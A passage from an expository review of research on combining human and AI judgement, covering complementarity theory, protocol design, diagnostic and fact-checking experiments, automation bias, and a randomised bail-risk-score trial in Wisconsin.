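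The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that combinations usually fail. Like the no-free-lunch theorems for learning methods, it shows that any improvement depends on further facts about the cases. The hospital's rule would work well if disputed patients were usually ill, and the hospital could check this by following up a sample of them. A doctor may also have information about a patient that neither the doctor's probability nor the AI's reflects.

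### Errors that overlap

One such fact is how often the human and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose again that each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so someone who always sided with the right party would be right in 96%. If both are wrong in 15% of cases, that figure falls to 85%. Actual teams will do worse because people don't always know which party is right, but a large overlap in errors limits even the best team.

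Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*, applied this idea to people and neural networks that classified the same images. Their statistical model combines the answers and confidence scores of both. They found that a human and an AI can do better together than a pair of humans or a pair of AIs, even if one is less accurate than the other, as long as the gap is small enough. How large the gap can be depends on the correlation between the human's and the AI's confidence scores.

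A less accurate party can improve a numerical estimate if its errors are not too closely correlated with the other party's. Suppose an AI's estimates of blood pressure are typically off by 5 mmHg and a nurse's by 10 mmHg, and neither is too high or too low on average. Combining the two, with a little weight on the nurse's estimate, is more accurate than using the AI's alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 5/10, or 0.5. The less accurate the nurse is relative to the AI, the lower that correlation must be.

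Using a condition like this requires knowing the accuracies and the correlation. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study the case where a person doesn't know how accurate the AI is. Their example is a scientist who uses a language model to forecast the results of experiments. She can easily collect hundreds of its forecasts and compare them with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out how accurate the forecasts are.

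In the basic model, a scientist's forecast and an AI's forecast each reflect the truth plus random noise. If the scientist knew how the two forecasts and the truth were related, she would benefit from any information in the AI's forecast that hers lacked, as long as that information had some linear relation to the truth. But she knows only that the AI's forecast has at least some positive relation to the truth. She wants a rule for using it that does not increase her average error with any AI that meets this condition.

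Byun and Wilder prove that she can find a rule that is sure to help if her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The part of the AI's forecast that she couldn't have predicted from her own then always points towards the truth, so she can safely move her forecast a little in that direction. If the errors are positively correlated, that part might point the wrong way. She can then be sure of an improvement only if

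*γ* < *δN*.

Here *δ* is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's forecast and the truth, and *γ* is the highest she considers possible between her errors and the AI's. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. *N* is the share of the variance in her own forecasts that is noise. If *δ* is 0.5, *γ* must be below 0.2 when *N* is 40%, but below 0.05 for a better forecaster whose *N* is only 10%. It is therefore harder to be sure that the AI will help when the human is a better forecaster.

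Byun and Wilder found that human and language-model errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science benchmarks, which makes it harder to improve accuracy by combining their judgments. Telling the model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlations but didn't consistently remove them.

The scientist could still have reason to use the AI despite these results, which depend on her asking for a guarantee that covers every possibility she can't rule out. If she were willing to assign probabilities to how good the AI might be, she could use it more freely and expect to gain on average. How reliable that expectation was would depend on how accurate her probabilities were.

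### Confidence that separates right from wrong

A person can also use the AI's confidence to decide when to follow it. *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced earlier, derives how much this helps. Consider a doctor who is right 70% of the time on every kind of case, and two AI systems. The first is right in 75% of cases but is always equally confident. The second is right in 70% of cases, but its confidence varies. In half the cases it is highly confident and right 95% of the time, and in the other half it is unsure and right 45% of the time.

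With the first system, the doctor can do no better than to follow it always, which gives 75%. With the second, the doctor can follow the confident answers and rely on her own judgement otherwise, which gives

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

The general formula in *Beyond Accuracy* allows confidence to vary continuously. Let *h* be the human's accuracy and *a* the AI's. Let *d* be the distance between the AI's average confidence on right answers and on wrong answers, in standard deviations, after a transformation that gives confidence a bell-shaped distribution. The human follows the AI whenever its confidence makes it more likely than she is to be right. The accuracy of the final decision is then

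*h*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)],

where *r* = (logit *h* − logit *a*)/*d* − *d*/2. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, and logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Φ(*r*) is the share of the AI's right answers that the human sets aside because the AI isn't confident enough, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. Ideally, the first share would be small and the second large, which requires a large *d*.

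Suppose a human is right 70% of the time. Combining her with an AI that is also right 70% of the time, and whose confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 85% of the time, gives an accuracy of 81%. An AI that is right 75% of the time, but whose confidence is higher for the right answer only 60% of the time, gives a combined accuracy of 76%. If the human can only guess, she should always follow the AI, so the combined accuracy depends only on the AI's accuracy.

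The formula describes a near-ideal user, who knows how likely she is to be right and how likely the AI is to be right at each level of confidence. It also assumes that she is as accurate when the AI's confidence is low as when it is high. If the same cases are hard for both, she will be less accurate on the cases where she relies on her own judgment, and the formula will overestimate the team's accuracy.

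In the experiment that supported the formula, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common colour. They had help from AI assistants that differed in accuracy and in how informative their confidence was.

### Asking a second person to break ties

Mathematical models can also predict the accuracy of a protocol before anyone uses it. One such protocol is the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues compared with AI advice. A human and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's output.

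Let the humans be right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and assume that all the judgements are independent. The tree gives the right answer when both initial judgements are right, or when exactly one is right and the second human is right too:

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

With *h* = 70% and *a* = 80%, this is 56% + 9.8% + 16.8%, or about 83%. Predicting accuracy under the usual advice protocol also requires knowing how often people accept advice that contradicts them. Berger and colleagues found that, on average, people accepted such advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. With the same values of *h* and *a*, these rates give an accuracy of about 75%.

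Rearranging the formula shows when the tree is more accurate than the AI alone. This requires

*a* < *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²).

When humans are right 70% of the time, the tree can be more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below about 84%. Above that level, the AI is more likely to be right than two humans who agree against it, so letting them outvote it lowers accuracy. In one of the data sets, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70% there, far below the AI's.

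Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten data sets with over 41,000 human judgements on skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, rearrest and other subjects. They paired people who had judged the same cases without AI and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI also explained its advice, the tree was clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all on fake reviews.

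However, the humans and the AI weren't independent. When the first human and the AI disagreed, the tiebreaker was right in 71% of cases if the AI was right, but only 47% if the AI was wrong. Under the formula's assumptions, these figures would be equal. People apparently tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI. The tree still did well because the AI was right in most disagreements, and tiebreakers supported it far more often than people given advice changed their minds.

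The model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advised human would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is a good test of the formulas but not quite a forecast, because Berger and colleagues took people's accuracy and their responses to advice from the same data sets. To make a forecast, a hospital would have to measure these quantities itself or assume that its doctors resemble the participants.

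Nobody used the tree to make decisions in these comparisons. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed and might take more care, or might resent the extra work. The tree also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of its advantage may come from extra human effort. A comparison with two people who both receive AI advice would show how much of the advantage comes from keeping the judgements independent.

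### Predicting many protocols from one experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) predicts the accuracy of a wide range of protocols from a single experiment. The protocols are for yes-or-no questions for which an AI gives a calibrated probability. For each case, a protocol either lets the AI decide or passes the case to a person, who is told the AI's exact probability, a rougher version of it or nothing.

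Their method depends on one function, *V*(*x*), the share of cases that people decide correctly when the AI tells them the probability of "yes" is *x*. Economists call this a sufficient statistic, because the designer doesn't need to know anything else about how people behave. They may distrust the AI, overrate their own judgment, or stop trying when the AI seems sure, but *V* already includes how all this affects accuracy.

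To predict a protocol's accuracy, the designer averages *V* over the probabilities people will see, weighting each by how often they will see it. When the AI decides alone, its accuracy is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. So if people are less accurate than that at some value of *x*, the AI should decide those cases itself.

To estimate *V*, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people in July 2024 to judge 30 statements each as true or false. The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, and participants could search the web. They also saw a probability from the language model GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

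The averages were similar, but the results differed greatly depending on the probability the AI gave. When it gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people were less accurate than if they had followed it. The protocol predicted to work best therefore lets the AI decide those confident cases and leaves the rest to people.

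The shape of *V* also determines how much people should be told. A designer could show people a probability of 50% for some cases where it is actually 40% and others where it is 60%. This would help only if *V*(50%) were higher than the average of *V*(40%) and *V*(60%). The estimated curve is convex, so the average is higher, and the best protocol shows people the exact probability for every case they decide.

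#### The assumption

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer arrived at it. For example, they must be equally accurate when "70%" is the AI's exact probability and when it is the average of an even mix of cases at 50% and 90%.

This holds if, among cases with the same right answer, the person's own information is independent of the AI's, and the person combines the two correctly. It can also hold for people who give the AI too much or too little weight. It fails if both have the same information. Suppose an AI is certain about every case, half of them "yes" and half "no", but the designer hides this and reports 50% each time. A person with the same information as the AI would be right every time. If the AI's true probability were 50% for every case, the reports would be the same, but that person could only guess.

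#### The predictions and the results

In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested five protocols on new participants, who each judged eight statements under every protocol.

| Protocol | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
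| People decide everything and see its probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without its probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The predicted order of the protocols was also right, except for two whose results were too close to distinguish. The prediction for the third protocol is the accuracy in the first experiment, so the drop to 72.3% reflects some difference between the two experiments.

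The theory's largest error was in predicting how much AI advice helps, which is the question most users would ask. It predicted that showing people the AI's probabilities would raise their accuracy by 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5 points. Part of this error came from the difference between the experiments. The rest probably arose because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people, so people did better without the AI than the theory predicted. Taken together, the differences between predictions and results were larger than chance would easily explain.

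The protocol with three rough probabilities tested the theory in more detail. The theory predicted that people would be right 73% of the time on statements the AI rated as probably false, and they were. For statements it rated as probably true, the theory predicted 79% and the result was 78%. An older method, which assumes that people are as accurate on these statements with the AI as without it, predicts 61% and 74%.

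Agarwal and colleagues derived useful expected accuracies for protocols they had not yet tried, but only after measuring *V* with 45,000 judgements, each with a known right answer. The second experiment used similar people and the same kind of statement. For doctors reading X-rays, *V* would have to be measured again, and the doctors might have different weaknesses. The participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's information and far too much to their own, whereas professional radiologists in an earlier study that the paper cites mainly gave too little weight to the AI.

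### The most that a protocol could add

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker to calculate how much a protocol could be improved. Their rational baseline is the accuracy of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Their rational benchmark is the accuracy of someone who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right in such a case, and always chooses the better one.

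Suppose a doctor and an AI agree on 800 of 1,000 patients and are both right about 700 of them. They disagree about 100 adults, for whom the AI is right 90 times and the doctor 10, and about 100 children, for whom the AI is right 30 times and the doctor 70. Always following the AI gives 700 + 90 + 30 = 820 right answers, and always following the doctor gives 700 + 10 + 70 = 780, so the baseline is 82%. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI for adults and the doctor for children, which gives 700 + 90 + 70 = 860. The benchmark is therefore 86%, and choosing between the two recommendations can add at most four points to the baseline.

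The framework also separates two reasons for falling short. Suppose the doctor follows the AI for 20 of the disputed adults and 20 of the disputed children, chosen without regard to who is right. Her accuracy is 78.8%. If she had followed the AI just as often but only for adults, it would have been 81.2%. So she loses 2.4 points by following the AI in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. She loses the other 4.8 points, from 81.2% to 86%, by following it too rarely, which is called reliance loss.

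These losses need different remedies. Telling the doctor how accurate the AI is might lead her to follow it more often, but it wouldn't help her see that the AI is better with adults than with children. The older practice of calling every rejected right answer under-reliance and every accepted wrong answer over-reliance doesn't distinguish the two losses.

Calculating the benchmark requires ground truth, because it depends on how often each party is right in each kind of case. The benchmark is an upper limit only for decisions based on the information in the case and the two recommendations. A second human's judgement adds information, so the hybrid confirmation tree could in principle exceed the benchmark.

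Agarwal and colleagues made a similar calculation for their fact-checking task. They trained a statistical model to combine the AI's probabilities with those that participants reported after seeing the AI's, and it was right 75.3% of the time. The participants themselves were right 73.3% of the time. The best of the five protocols, which divided the cases between people and the AI, was right 74.9% of the time, so combining the two sets of probabilities would have added little.

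The possible gain also shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used the same *V* to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026. With web search, the model alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The protocol with the highest predicted accuracy passes 13.9% of statements to people, but its predicted accuracy is only 86.7%. If people decided everything and saw the model's probabilities, predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

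These predictions assume that people would respond to a stated probability from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o, which nobody has tested. Some of the reference answers may also be faulty. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which the new model disagreed with the database and found the database's answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share is typical of such disagreements, about 8% of all the statements have an unreliable reference answer, so this data set can't confirm a gain of 0.3 points.

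## Controlled experiments on people advised by AI

In a controlled experiment, researchers give people cases with known answers and randomly decide who gets AI advice and in what form. With enough participants, the groups differ in little except the advice, so a clear difference in accuracy is probably due to the advice. Such experiments can also measure the quantities used in the last section's theories, such as how often people accept advice that contradicts their own judgment.

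### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

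People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on average. They did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone:

| Results included | People with AI minus the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| AI better than the human | −0.54 |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 |

Approving a loan is a deciding task, and drafting a legal brief is a creating task. Only 34 of the results came from creating tasks. Their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference in average gain between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

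Comparing the pair with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone is slightly too strict. If the two are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the pair is then compared with that lucky score. This should matter mainly where the two were close.

Whether people and an AI together did better than either alone depended most on which of them was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People alone correctly classified 81% of bird images, and with the AI they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI, which was less than the 73% they would have reached by always following it.

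Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that the human's and the AI's errors are independent, that people keep their answer when both are right, and that they never find the right answer when both are wrong. Under these assumptions, when only one of the two was right, people chose the right answer about 86% of the time on the bird task but only 60% of the time on the review task. Always siding with the AI in those review cases would have been right 69% of the time.

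*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies, and found much the same pattern as the 2024 meta-analysis as a whole. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, people with AI did worse by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

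The same three researchers did both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked another 30. The model found no errors in the extracted figures, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models may make the same mistakes.

Neither average is a good forecast for a particular hospital or bank. In both meta-analyses, over 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Many of the results also concern speed or text quality, so they can't be converted into a percentage of correct decisions.

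### Doctors with a language model

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they were scored on the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. The scores therefore measure the quality of reasoning as well as accuracy. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors with only conventional resources. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −4 to 8 points, which excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

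The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to make the AI easier to use well. They had 70 US doctors paste each whole case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own analysis. One group saw this analysis before answering. The other group answered first and then pasted in their answers too, and the AI compared these with its own analysis, pointed out disagreements and criticised both.

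The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis from the start scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results, though the abstract gives 90%. Both groups' final scores were lower than the AI's, but not significantly.

Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from doctors looking at the case a second time. A second look can't explain the 85%, because those doctors answered only once. Doctors in this trial gained more from AI than those in the trial by Goh and colleagues, even though both trials used versions of GPT-4 and the same scoring scheme. The new protocol is a plausible reason, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to the protocols, and the doctors in the two trials may have differed in other ways.

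The benefit also depends on the doctor's experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists who used a medical model called AMIE made fewer errors overall. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, such as invented scan findings, in 6.5% of its responses. According to the paper, they caught most hallucinations, but the 6.5% leaves out any they missed.

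### Members of the public seeking medical advice

A doctor in the experiment by Everett and colleagues could paste in the whole case, but a patient at home has to decide which symptoms to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, as if the symptoms were their own. They then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual sources, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

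Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and was more likely to name a relevant condition.

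The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. They often missed it because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never added any more symptoms. When the model mentioned a relevant condition, people included one in their final answer at most about half the time. The models made an average of 2.2 suggestions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

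The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The models usually did well on related questions from medical licensing exams, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

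The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. A newer model might produce better questions and lose less information. Bean and colleagues think newer models will do better on benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will also do better.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Bean and colleagues' participants often ignored correct advice (under-reliance) by leaving it out of their answers. Following wrong advice (over-reliance) is harder to measure when the AI is seldom wrong, so researchers often plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in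 three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received only sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some wrong advice. If the second group was also right 90.5% of the time on the three unaltered cases, it was right only about 62% of the time on the altered ones. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether these doctors would have been more accurate without advice.

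The effect can be much larger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. More experienced radiologists were affected less, but their accuracy still fell.

How carefully people check advice can also depend on how good it usually is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A formula that uses the new AI's accuracy but assumes people behave as before may therefore give a wrong prediction of a team's accuracy after an upgrade.

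#### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 121 members of the public accepted or rejected 12 loan applications with advice from an AI. The advice was right for eight applications and wrong for four. Some participants also saw the AI's prediction of how much money each option would make or lose. In the preliminary results, these participants followed the advice more often than the others did, especially when it was wrong.

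To see what such a change does to accuracy, suppose a lender follows half of the AI's advice on these 12 loans, regardless of whether it is right. She follows four of the eight right recommendations and overrides two of the four wrong ones, so she makes six right decisions. Compare two changes to the display:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
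| Original display | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 12 |
| Display A | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 12 |
| Display B | 4 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 7 of 12 |

Displays A and B both raise the advised person's accuracy from 50% to 58%. Display A only makes her agree with the AI more often, without making her better at telling right advice from wrong, while display B helps her reject wrong advice.

The difference matters if the AI becomes less accurate. Suppose the economy changes and the AI is right about only four of the next 12 loans, while the lender follows right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. With the original display she would again make six right decisions. With display A she would make five, and with display B eight. Reporting only accuracy before the change would have made the two displays look equally good. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report how people rely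 on the AI as well as how accurate their decisions are.

The lending experiment also had a selective-labels problem, so the researchers used a model's estimates to determine which decision was correct. They call advice "wrong" when it disagrees with those estimates.

### Explanations, confidence and judging first

Researchers have tried many ways of presenting AI advice. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explaining the advice nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it explained its advice, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

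*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of AI advice in a single experiment, in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. Some had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either of these gains could be due to chance.

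However, GPT-4's accuracy also varied with the format. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave one diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and only the first diagnosis was counted. Some of the radiologists' gain may therefore come from more accurate advice rather than a better explanation. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. This check leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, so it doesn't show that the reasoning was useless.

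The list seems to have encouraged over-reliance. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses in the other formats. But GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and only four of the 20 when it reasoned step by step, so some mistakes may have been harder to spot.

An explanation can give people something to check, but it can also make the AI seem more competent. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both in an experiment where 200 people classified prices. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning right answers more often. The researchers randomly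 assigned only the explanations, so the evidence that trusting the AI or holding it responsible caused the errors is weaker.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in the advice on three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice on each case. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other doctors, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

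The traffic light gave these doctors new information, because Qazi and colleagues based it on ratings by three language models from other families. Those models may find it easier to spot an error planted in another model's advice than one that model made itself. Research on correlated errors shows that language models often make the same mistakes, and when they do, the light could be green for wrong advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

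Another approach is to have people judge before they see the advice, so that they have their own answer to compare with the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues mention the risk that people will cling to their first answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

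In this study, doctors who answered first showed their answers to the AI. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggest that the doctors' answers influenced its analysis, so the study did not test fully independent judgements. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer may repeat the doctor's mistake. The hybrid confirmation tree of Berger and colleagues avoids this problem because neither party sees the other's judgement.

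### Using a laboratory result elsewhere

An experiment can show that a display or protocol changed accuracy for the people, cases and AI tested. Applying the result elsewhere often requires breaking the average effect into parts, such as how often the AI was wrong and how much each error lowered accuracy. In the planted-error trial with GPT-4o, wrong advice in half the cases lowered average accuracy by about 14 points, or about 29 points in those cases if the others were unaffected. If an AI gave wrong advice in 5% of cases and doctors reacted to it in the same way, average accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points.

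But doctors might react differently. They may check less carefully when errors are rare, as the recruiters did with the better AI, in which case they would lose more than 29 points per error. A strong model's errors may also be more convincing than planted ones, or may occur in cases that are hard for doctors too. All of this can change with a new model, and experiments take so long to publish that the models they tested are usually out of date, with even ChatGPT-5.1 no longer recent.

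Written cases also leave out much of what makes real decisions hard. They already contain the relevant facts, and no patient will suffer from a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues note that their participants didn't feel the stress of having the symptoms. Stress might make people check advice more carefully or accept it more readily, and the experiment can't show which.

Most of these experiments are also short. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on one day, before and after seeing a model's output, and could not consult any other source in between. This prevents outside reading from affecting the results, but at work a doctor could look up a rare disease. A one-day experiment also cannot show whether, after six months of use, doctors would have learned to recognise the model's typical mistakes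 or stopped looking for them.

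## Trials in clinics and courts

In a field trial, researchers randomly assign AI advice to people doing their ordinary work, so the patients and defendants are real. But they can no longer choose cases with known answers. They have to work out the right answers from what happens afterwards, and they often see only part of it.

### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of hearings, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on the person's age and criminal history, along with a recommendation for one of the two options. The tool uses a short list of factors, so it is closer to Burgess's parole formula than to a language model. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*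 analyses 1,891 first arrests from this trial.

The researchers count two kinds of error. A mistaken release is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond.

Because of selective labels, the researchers can't count the second kind. If the judge grants a signature bond, they can later see whether the person was rearrested. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Some of these people stay in jail, and those who pay and leave may behave differently because they have money at stake. The researchers can't assume that these people would have acted like similar people who were given signature bonds, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the records. They therefore can't calculate the judge's accuracy,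 with or without the scores.

They can still calculate how much the scores change it. Take these invented figures:

| Per 1,000 hearings | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 175 | 160 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 525 | 520 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Let *N* be the number of people per 1,000 who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The number of unnecessary bail decisions is *N* − 525 without the scores and *N* − 520 with them. The scores therefore add 5 unnecessary bail decisions and prevent 15 mistaken releases, so the judge makes 10 fewer errors per 1,000 hearings, whatever *N* is. But the scores do more harm than good if an unnecessary bail decision is more than three times as bad as a mistaken release.

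Besides random assignment, this calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that the scores affect the defendant's conduct only through the judge's decision. This would be false if the judge told defendants their scores. The second is that the judge's decision in one hearing doesn't depend on whether earlier hearings included scores. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible. But a judge who sees scores in half of all hearings might learn which facts raise them and use that in the other half, which would make the scores look less useful than they are.

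#### Comparing the judge with the recommendation alone

The tool never decided a case alone, but researchers can compute its recommendation for every case. When the tool and the judge agree, they are equally accurate. When the judge granted a signature bond and the tool recommended cash bail, the person's later conduct shows which was right. The outcome needed to compare them is missing only when the judge required cash bail and the tool recommended a signature bond.

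Suppose 1,000 hearings produce 200 disagreements of the first kind, and 50 of those people commit a new crime. The tool is then right in 50 cases and the judge in 150. Suppose there are also 100 disagreements of the second kind, whose outcomes are unknown. If the tool were right in all of them, it would make as many errors overall as the judge. If it were wrong in all of them, it would make 200 more. The tool therefore can't be more accurate than the judge, even though a third of the disputed outcomes are missing. The researchers' full method narrows such ranges further by combining data from both groups.

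#### The results

Without seeing the tool's recommendations, the judge disagreed with them in about 30% of cases. Seeing them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but didn't significantly change the total error rate or the rate of either kind of error. The same was true among men, women, white arrestees and non-white arrestees.

A small effect remains possible. If the judge granted signature bonds in three quarters of hearings and a quarter of those people committed a new crime, a simple comparison of two groups this size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The researchers adjusted for each case's characteristics, which may have made their estimates somewhat more precise.

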